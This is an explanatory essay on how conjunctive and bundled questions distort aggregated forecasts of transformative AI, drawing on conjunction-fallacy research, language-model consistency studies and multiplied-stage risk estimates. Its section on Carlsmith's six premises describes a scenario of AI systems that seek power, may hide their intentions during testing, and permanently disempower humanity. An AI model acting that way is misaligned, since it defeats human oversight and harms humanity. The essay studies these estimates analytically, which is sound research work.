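# How conjunctive and bundled questions distort aggregated forecasts of transformative AI

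## What bundled questions are and how forecasts of AI are collected

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Policymakers and researchers use forecasts to estimate when it will arrive and what it will do. Many people each give a date or a probability, and an organiser combines their answers into one figure. That figure applies only to the question as it was worded. Many of these questions contain several claims, such as when a capability will arrive, how developers will reach it and what will happen to the economy, and readers cannot tell from a single number which of the claims the forecasters doubted.

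Suppose an organiser asks, "Before 2036, will AI systems do most of the research that leads to an AI able to do any desk job, and will that AI push growth of the world economy above 10% in a single year?" The question combines a date, a capability, a mechanism and an outcome. Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both answer 10%.

| Before 2036 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| An AI able to do any desk job exists | 80% | 25% |
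| If it does, AI systems did most of the research | 50% | 50% |
| If both, growth passes 10% in a year | 25% | 80% |
| The whole question | 10% | 10% |

Ana expects machines to take over office work within a decade and the economy to absorb them slowly. Ben doubts that they will take over office work but expects an upheaval if they do. Both answer 10%, so the average is also 10% and looks like consensus. If they learned that the desk-job AI would arrive in time, Ana's answer would rise to 12.5% and Ben's to 40%. If the question resolved negatively in 2036, nobody could tell from that result alone whose view had been more accurate.

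### Terms and two rules of probability

An operationalization is the concrete, checkable event that a question writer chooses to stand for a vague idea. This choice greatly affects what a forecast means. Three surveys, for example, define HLMI (high-level or human-level machine intelligence) differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes every cognitive task but excludes physical work such as plumbing. Sometimes no ready measure exists. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates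 AI systems, needed a way to compare the performance of successive models. It judged that no single benchmark could do this faithfully, so it used the verdict of an imaginary panel of experts on the models' relative economic value.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding which answer turned out correct. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, likens them to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them differently, one will probably score poorly through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

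A conjunctive question resolves yes only if several conditions all hold. For example, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A yes therefore requires a system that meets the performance and cost thresholds, is commercially available, and is recognised as AGI by more than half of the panel.

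A bundled question combines several separable claims under one answer. The claims may be joined with "and", as in a conjunctive question, joined with "or", or presented as scenarios from which the respondent chooses the best fit.

Two events are nested when one cannot happen without the other. AI that beats workers at every economically relevant task also beats them at 90% of those tasks, and anything that happens by 2030 has happened by 2040. "AGI exists" and "most panelists say that AGI exists" are not nested, because most panelists could fail to recognize AGI that exists or say that it exists when it doesn't.

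For nested events the arithmetic is strict. The conjunction rule says that

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every future in which both A and B happen is a future in which A happens. Ben gives 25% to the desk-job AI. If he gave 30% to the desk-job AI together with fast growth, he would contradict himself, whatever he believes about economics. A question built with "or" works the other way round: its probability can never be lower than that of any of its parts. "Which scenario fits best" obeys neither limit, because a scenario can be the best fit on offer while half of its details fail.

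The chain rule gives the exact size of a conjunction:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Ana's column follows this rule: 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10. The word "given" matters because multiplying unconditional probabilities can give the wrong answer. A forecaster might put 25% on the desk-job AI, and think fast growth is 80% likely if it arrives and impossible otherwise. Their probability for both is 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%, which is also their unconditional probability for fast growth. Multiplying the two unconditional figures, 25% and 20%, gives 5%, a quarter of the right answer.

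### Where the published numbers come from

Expert surveys ask many people in a field the same questions. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues to take the survey that Grace and colleagues report. About 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organisers paid them for their time regardless of their answers, and nobody scores their forecasts. Grace and colleagues took three points from each person (for example, the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance), fitted a smooth probability curve through them, and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, which may not be a year that any respondent named. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

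Forecasting platforms take answers from volunteers. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up to the platform and submit a probability. Forecasters can revise their answers until the question closes. The headline figure is a median weighted towards recent forecasts. Staff decide how each question resolves. They can also declare it "ambiguous" if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question's wording does not fit them. Nobody is scored in either case.

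Otherwise the platform scores forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which they do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows why the score shouldn't simply be the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If the question were whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% would score 0.72 on average, and a false answer of 5% would score 0.80. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The honest answer then averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%.

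The rule rewards forecasters only for reporting their honest probability for the question as written, whatever their reasons for it. On Metaculus' baseline scale, where a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100, Ana and Ben would each get about +85 if the growth question resolved No and −232 if it resolved Yes.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi replace the score with profit and loss. Participants use real or virtual currency to buy shares in an event if they think the price implies too low a probability, and sell if they think it implies too high a one. If a share pays one dollar when the event happens, a price of ten cents implies a probability of roughly 10%. That price is the headline figure, and it gives more weight to people who stake more. Ana and Ben would both have no reason to trade at ten cents.

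Structured panels are a middle ground between surveys and platforms. The organiser picks the members, pays them, and regularly sends them new questions. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the panel's first three rounds. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes based on proper scoring rules. For most quantities, the published figure is the median of the experts' median forecasts. Where members spread 100% across several categories, the organisers report averages instead, because medians might not add up to 100%.

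Accuracy prizes can do little directly to improve forecasts on a question that resolves in 2100. Murphy and colleagues therefore mix near and distant questions, so they can later check whether people who did well on the near ones hold different views about the distant ones. This plan is sensible, but it assumes that skill at forecasting next year's benchmark scores carries over to forecasting the middle of the century, which no one can yet test.

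### Telling a real difference from a distortion

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, and much of the difference is legitimate because harder events should get later dates. Respondents to the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, while respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 2047. But the first group was forecasting cognitive tasks and the second all tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a house. The surveys also reached different people in different years, so the 17-year gap is not evidence that the wording misled anyone.

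If a group gives 20% to the desk-job AI and 30% to the desk-job AI plus fast growth, its estimates are inconsistent, because a conjunction cannot be more likely than either of its parts. When every member of a group obeys this conjunction rule, the group's mean and median obey it too, so a reversal in either one means that some member broke it. This holds only if the same people answered both questions. If the organiser split one group at random between the questions, a reversal is evidence of a violation only if it is larger than chance would produce. If two unrelated crowds answered, it may mean only that one crowd is more optimistic.

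Distortion also shows when people give different numbers for the same event depending on how the question is worded, which psychologists call a framing effect. Random assignment provides good evidence of this effect. AI Impacts randomly asks half of its respondents how probable a milestone is by a given year, and the other half by which year it reaches a given probability. Both halves are describing the same curve, so their answers should agree apart from chance differences. It is often hard to establish that two wordings describe the same event. If a respondent thinks "every occupation" is harder to achieve than "every task", these are different events to that respondent, and some of the gap between their two answers is a real difference rather than a framing effect.

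The last kind of distortion can occur even when no forecaster makes a mistake, because someone reports a forecast as the answer to a different question from the one forecasters were asked. The 2026 AGI results come close to this. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that a majority would recognise AGI before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The write-up states that assumption in its text but omits it from the heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" and so reads like an even chance of AGI by that year. Without the assumption, the chain rule gives about 40% by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and 60% by 2065 (0.80 × 0.75), so the year with even odds falls between the two. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two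 separate answers. A footnote in the same write-up also describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so anyone who quotes the heading with that definition is reporting a forecast that no panelist made.

Error can enter at five points between a forecaster's beliefs and a published figure, and the growth question could go wrong at each of them. In judgment, Ana may find the story of AI building better AI so easy to picture that she rates the whole sequence as more likely than one of its steps. In reading the question, one person may take "any desk job" to include running a company while another thinks of data entry; Murphy and colleagues dropped an item on AI use in schools from their analysis because so many people had misread it. At resolution, someone must decide what counts as "most of the research", perhaps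 ten years after the phrase was written. In averaging, Ana and Ben are counted as holding the same opinion. In reporting, "10% for fast growth from AI-built AI before 2036" could become "experts see a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2036", although Ana gave 80% for the closest thing to human-level AI.

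## How added detail raises or lowers the probability people give

People often give an event a higher probability once someone adds a condition to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old who majored in philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

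The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda and reported that as a probability. In a longer version with eight statements about her, the average ranking by probability closely matched another group's ranking by resemblance. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the character sketch and described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

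Training did little to prevent the error. In the eight-statement version, doctoral students in decision science broke the conjunction rule about as often (85%) as undergraduates with no background in statistics (89%). Physicians made the same error in medical questions, where on average 91% ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Statistics courses did help when the two statements about Linda were easy to compare. On a simple rating scale, 36% of graduate students with several such courses broke the rule, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

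### Forecasts with a cause attached

Tversky and Kahneman ran two experiments on forecasts in 1982. In April, 245 students estimated how likely various events were to happen in 1983. In July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, did the same. Some respondents saw only an outcome, and others saw the outcome together with an event that might cause it.

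| Outcome in 1983 | Added event | Respondents | Outcome alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California causes it | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

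The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but all three gaps are too large to be easily explained by chance.

On the question about Poland, professionals rated the combination more than three times as likely as one of its parts, though the absolute gap was a third of a percentage point. The events were remote and the answer scale started at "less than .01%", so the experiment does not show how much adding a cause would raise a forecast of 30% or 60%. Tversky and Kahneman also chose their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results do not measure how common such errors are.

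They trace the effect to the link between cause and outcome. People find it more natural to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be after an invasion than how likely both are. The first probability is high, and it raises their estimate of the second. In terms of the chain rule, people attend to P(break given invasion) and neglect how unlikely the invasion is.

A question about heart attacks supports this explanation. In one version, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man, Mr F., was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age given was that of an unrelated man, Mr G., and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, 29% made the error. The students weren't simply estimating the probability of a heart attack given that a man was over 55. In a version about percentages, those who made the error estimated on average that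 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, while another group, asked only about the men over 55, estimated on average that 59% of them had had one.

Adding a motive raised probability judgments, as adding a cause did. In a problem about a convicted smuggler, 23% of students thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the problem said he had killed the employee to stop them talking to the police. From cases like this, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that mentioning a cause tends to inflate the probability people give an outcome when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely itself and wouldn't have come to mind anyway. They suspect the effect was weaker in the oil problem because anyone who imagines a collapse in consumption already thinks of prices.

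If they are right, we would expect people new to the idea of AI systems doing most of the research and thereby speeding up growth to give more inflated answers to a question that describes it than AI researchers who discuss it every week. But familiarity may not prevent this inflation. In AI Impacts' surveys, AI researchers gave a higher median probability to human extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control over AI than to the same outcome from AI in general.

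### Naming the parts of an event

A question can also gain detail through the word "or". Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. In their theory, every description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is

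P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a forecaster's support is 2 for "growth passes 10% by 2036" and 8 for "growth stays below 10%". The forecaster answers 2/10, or 20%. The question writer then spells out the event as "growth passes 10% by 2036 through automated research, cheap robots or anything else". This covers the same futures, but it reminds the forecaster of routes they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. If the support rises to 3, the answer becomes 3/11, or 27%. Spelling out the alternative instead lowers the answer. If a list of things that could hold growth back raises the support for slow growth from 8 to 12, the answer falls from 20% to 2/14, or 14%.

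Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, refined the theory. When A1 and A2 are mutually exclusive parts that together make up A,

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Listing the ways an event could happen within one question raises the probability people give it. Asking about each way separately and adding the answers tends to raise the total further. An organiser who adds the answers to separate questions about three routes to fast growth should expect a higher figure than one who asks a single question about fast growth.

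Unpacking a category may remind people of possibilities they forgot, but it doesn't reliably make their estimates more accurate. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the probability that a death in the United States had a natural cause at 58%. Their separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, which was closer to the truth, since more than nine in ten American deaths are natural. But unpacking also raised the figure for unnatural deaths from 32% to 53%, which was further from the truth. The two unpacked totals add up to 126%.

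Specialists make this error too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that after experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada or Japan, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The inflation was worse among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many competing ideas and were otherwise the better forecasters. They could see some merit in every scenario, and they raised the probability of each without lowering the others. In another exercise from the book, Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end more violently than it did. The experts gave higher estimates when they first divided the violent endings into specific kinds.

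Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking can lower the probability people give, rather than raise it, when the named parts are untypical and have little evidence behind them, presumably because people then think about weak examples and forget the strong ones. The formula also implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite always total 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the totals were sometimes above 100% and sometimes below.

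### Equal splits over the listed options

A list of answer options can distort forecasts even if it contains no story. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend towards giving every listed option the same probability, a bias known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an equal split and don't adjust it enough to reflect their beliefs. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

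Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat an expert's answer as a weighted average of the underlying belief, the pull of the listed options and the pull of answers to earlier questions. Without the earlier questions, and with an equal split as the pull of the options, the idea comes down to

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (share of the options that mean yes),

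where w is the strength of the pull. Ben, the sceptical forecaster from the growth question, believes there is a 25% chance that an AI able to do any desk job will exist before 2036. Let w be 0.2. If the options are "before 2036" and "2036 or later", he answers 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50%, which is 30%. If the organiser divides the earlier period into four shorter ones, four of the five options mean "before 2036", and his answers for those four add up to 36%. If the organiser divides the later period into four instead, he gives 24%. His belief is the same throughout.

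The value of w is invented, and the real value probably varies a lot between people and topics. Since knowledge weakens the pull, the pull should be strongest for questions nobody knows much about, such as how AI will affect the economy in the 2040s.

### Compound events with known odds

People misjudge the probability of combined events even when they know the exact odds of each one. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets on drawing marbles from bags. One choice was between drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red and drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning the marble each time. Most people chose the seven draws, although that bet has only about a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷). Another choice was between the half-red bag and getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag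 that was 10% red. Most people chose the half-red bag, although the seven draws have about a 52% chance of winning (1 − 0.9⁷).

People seem to anchor on the odds of a single draw. They start at 90% and don't come down far enough, or start at 10% and don't go up far enough. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people overestimate the chance that a plan made of many likely steps will succeed, and underestimate the chance of failure when it can happen in many unlikely ways. This is also relevant to estimates that multiply the probabilities of many stages.

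Bar-Hillel's subjects underestimated "or" events because they judged the whole event at once and stayed too close to the probability of a single draw. The totals in the unpacking studies were too high because respondents gave each part too high a probability, and the researchers added these up. If a question asks whether AI will transform the economy by any of several routes, a single overall answer is therefore likely to be too low, and a sum of separate answers too high.

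A forecaster can also overestimate a conjunction without breaking the conjunction rule. Ana's figures for the three steps of the growth question imply 10% for the whole. If she answered 20%, her answer would be twice that but would still satisfy the rule, because it is below the 40% (0.80 × 0.50) that her figures imply for the first two steps together. Tversky and Kahneman regard the violations they found as an extreme symptom of a more general tendency to overrate events that fit a story.

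### Frequencies and the meaning of "probable"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that people make no error in the Linda problem. On the frequentist view, probabilities describe how often something happens in a long series of cases, so a judgment about one woman can't violate the laws of probability. He expected the supposed fallacy to shrink if people had to say how many women out of 100 fit each description.

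There is good evidence that people make fewer conjunction errors when they count cases, some of it from Tversky and Kahneman themselves. In the percentage version of their heart attack question, 65% of students broke the conjunction rule. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. Having students estimate the share of men over 55 before the share who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack cut the error rate from 65% to 31%, and combining this step with the count out of 100 cut it to 11%.

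The philosophical half of the objection is weaker in forecasting, where people give probabilities for single events and act on them. Suppose a trader thinks that the desk-job AI has a 20% chance and that the desk-job AI plus fast growth has a 30% chance. The trader would buy a one-dollar share in the combination for 30 cents and sell one in the desk-job AI for 20 cents. The trader then loses ten cents if both happen or the AI never arrives, and $1.10 if the AI arrives without fast growth. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

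Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer made a different objection, about language. In everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and "feminist bank teller" is a more believable description of Linda than "bank teller". A listener may also take "and" to join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", which would make the combination larger than either part. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out the first reading with a bet that never used the word "probability". Students picked a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65% chose a six-roll sequence that contained the whole of another option, a five-roll sequence. They seem to have picked the longer one because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

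Neither linguistic reading explains the forecasting experiments very well. Respondents chose numerical probabilities, which leaves less room for reading "probable" as "believable". A few may have read the "and" between an invasion and a suspension as "or", but nobody could read an earthquake "causing" a flood that way.

Hertwig and Kahneman tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman report that asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the conjunction effect, whichever phrase they used for the combination. When they also removed the unrelated filler statements, the effect disappeared with the clearer phrases Hertwig had proposed, such as "bank tellers who are feminists". Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

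Data from both sides of the dispute show that people judge a combination better when they can see how its parts fit together. Question writers can't easily use counting for transformative AI, since there aren't 100 comparable worlds to count, but they can still ask about the parts first.

### Superforecasters and language models

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test in which Mellers asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% and 41%, barely allowing for the extra three months. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, which is close to consistent, since 15% over three months implies about 28% over six if the risk is constant. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters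 did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on every kind of coherence test. These results are encouraging, but they come from laboratory problems and forecasts a few months ahead, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone resists a vivid story about the 2040s.

Language models now produce forecasts too, and recent ones do well on simple nested pairs. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave five models 50 tests of the conjunction rule, which they broke in 0–10% of cases. Some of this success may come from familiarity with famous problems. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of a decision model called Jev on an original and an edited problem. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong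 in all 500 runs of the edited version. One model and one edit are thin evidence, but they are a reason to distrust good scores on textbook problems.

Models are much less consistent when each question is asked in a separate chat than when all the questions share one conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) took questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark for AI systems, built related questions around them, and put them to three models. In separate chats, the models violated most of the probability rules tested in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

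Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar contrast with questions about share prices. They calculated the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's answers. This equals the smallest margin within which all the probabilities could be adjusted to make them consistent. Across 15 models, it ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone, answers became less consistent when questions joined two shares or two days, or when the user added a note giving a gut feeling of 70%. When a single query included all 14 events for a share, the inconsistency almost vanished.

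People who misjudge conjunctions usually give probabilities that are too high, but language models err in different directions. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models claims that were true only if several sub-claims were all true, and compared each model's direct answer with the probability implied by its answers about the parts. On some of these claims, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers that were too high by the equivalent of about 5 percentage points near the middle of the scale, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave answers that were about 8 points too low. Across all the problems, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 points of their implied figures on average. Andrews and Sarkar also show a case opposite to the usual unpacking effect, in which a model gave 40% and 38% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, a total of 78%, but 82% to the two ranges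 together.

Consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, although someone who is certain of a single wrong outcome is also perfectly consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that the best predictor of a model's accuracy was whether its answers obeyed the chain rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong model at the time, failed that check on 41% of one set of questions and 66% of another, and failed about a quarter of the checks on plain "and" questions. Adjusting another model's forecasts to obey a particular rule did not reliably make them more accurate.

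In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast groups of related events, then trained a second model to revise the forecasts using both the numbers and the reasoning behind them. The revisions reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and the average squared error of the forecasts by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the second model reduced the error by only 2.7%. When two forecasts conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the forecaster's reasoning helps identify which.

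| Effect | Feature of the question | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | It adds a fitting detail or a plausible cause with "and" | Up |
| Overestimated conjunctions | Several likely steps must all succeed | Up, often without breaking the conjunction rule |
| Underestimated disjunctions | Any one of several unlikely events is enough | Down |
| Unpacking the event | It names the event's parts | Usually up, most of all when someone adds separate answers; down if the parts are untypical |
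| Unpacking the alternative | It names ways in which the event could fail to happen | Usually down |
| Partition dependence | It divides the possibilities into listed options | Towards an equal split: up if more options mean yes, down if more mean no |
| Carryover | It follows related questions in a survey | Towards the earlier answers |
| Separate chats with a language model | The model can't see its other answers | No common direction |

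## Estimates made by multiplying stages

People tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain of likely steps will happen when they judge the chain as a whole. Forecasters can try to avoid this by estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results. Two well-known estimates about advanced AI use this method and arrive at low probabilities, which critics attribute partly to the method.

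### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power away from humanity. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. He divided the scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

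He thought it 65% likely that such systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070, based mostly on his own reading of AI progress. If they are, he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, because planning and awareness of the world help with many tasks. The other 20% mainly covers futures in which more specialised tools do those tasks just as well.

Carlsmith gave 40% to the next premise, that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway. He expects developers to have trouble controlling a system's goals when they select only for good behaviour. But he also expects testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, and thinks a system would need a fairly specific set of motives to hide its intentions.

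If all this holds, he put the chance that power-seeking systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage at 65%. Some developers will be careless, though smaller accidents may prompt a response first. He gave 40% to the damage growing until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Finally, he gave 95% to this loss being an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The product is

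0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He holds the number loosely. Low-end figures for the premises give about 0.1%, high-end figures give about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the six factors are enough to double their product. For example, raising both 65% factors to 75%, the 80% factor to 92%, and both 40% factors to 46% would give 10.4%.

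### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that employed Carlsmith, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report. Twenty-one of them answered on their own in September 2022. Other superforecasters then joined them to discuss the questions on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the Premises in "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians with his original figures.

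| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
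| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all hold, but they were far more optimistic about the last three. Their figures for those multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. A single question about catastrophe would have hidden this pattern, just as the growth question hid the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

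Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record on such distant questions. He also regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their product to only 0.5%.

When the superforecasters gave a probability for the whole argument, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual stages. The product of several medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product, so this difference doesn't by itself show that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low. In the 2022 round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, higher than the median answer of 0.3% for the whole argument.

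For 13 of the 21 people, the overall figure is almost exactly the product of their six stage figures. They probably calculated it, so their totals are weak evidence of what they would have said without the stages. Two others gave totals far higher than their stages imply. One person's stages multiply to 0.4%, but their total was 15%. The other's multiply to 0.007%, but their total was 5%. Each total matches that person's figure for the fifth premise, which suggests that they misread the question.

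The superforecasters also answered a shorter version. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. That's higher than 1%, but the deadline is 130 years later and the question specifies less about how the catastrophe happens, so the answers may well be consistent.

### Ten factors and a demanding definition

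In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and arrived at 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

| Step, given those above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
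| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
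| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The running-cost stage lowers the final estimate the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years. They were very unsure how much computation an AGI would need compared with a brain, so they combined a range of possible needs with a range of possible hardware to get a probability of 16% for this stage.

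Much of the result comes from how the forecast event was defined. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. A human-level AI that wrote celebrated books and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run, and neither would robots that could do most manual work but cost more than low-paid workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also took the definition to require large-scale deployment by 2043, although its wording concerns what AI *can* be trained to do.

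Removing factors shows roughly how much these requirements matter. Without the expansion of chips and power, the product is 0.9%. Without the requirements for low cost and robots as well, it is 9%, more than twenty times the published figure. These results are approximate because the remaining probabilities were conditional on the removed steps succeeding. Still, most of the gap between 0.4% and 9% reflects a harder event, and someone who quotes 0.4% as the chance of human-level AI by 2043 is applying it to an easier event than the one estimated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances by 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

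The $25 limit has the opposite effect. It is a generous interpretation of "human cost", since 90% of the world's workers earned less than that.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

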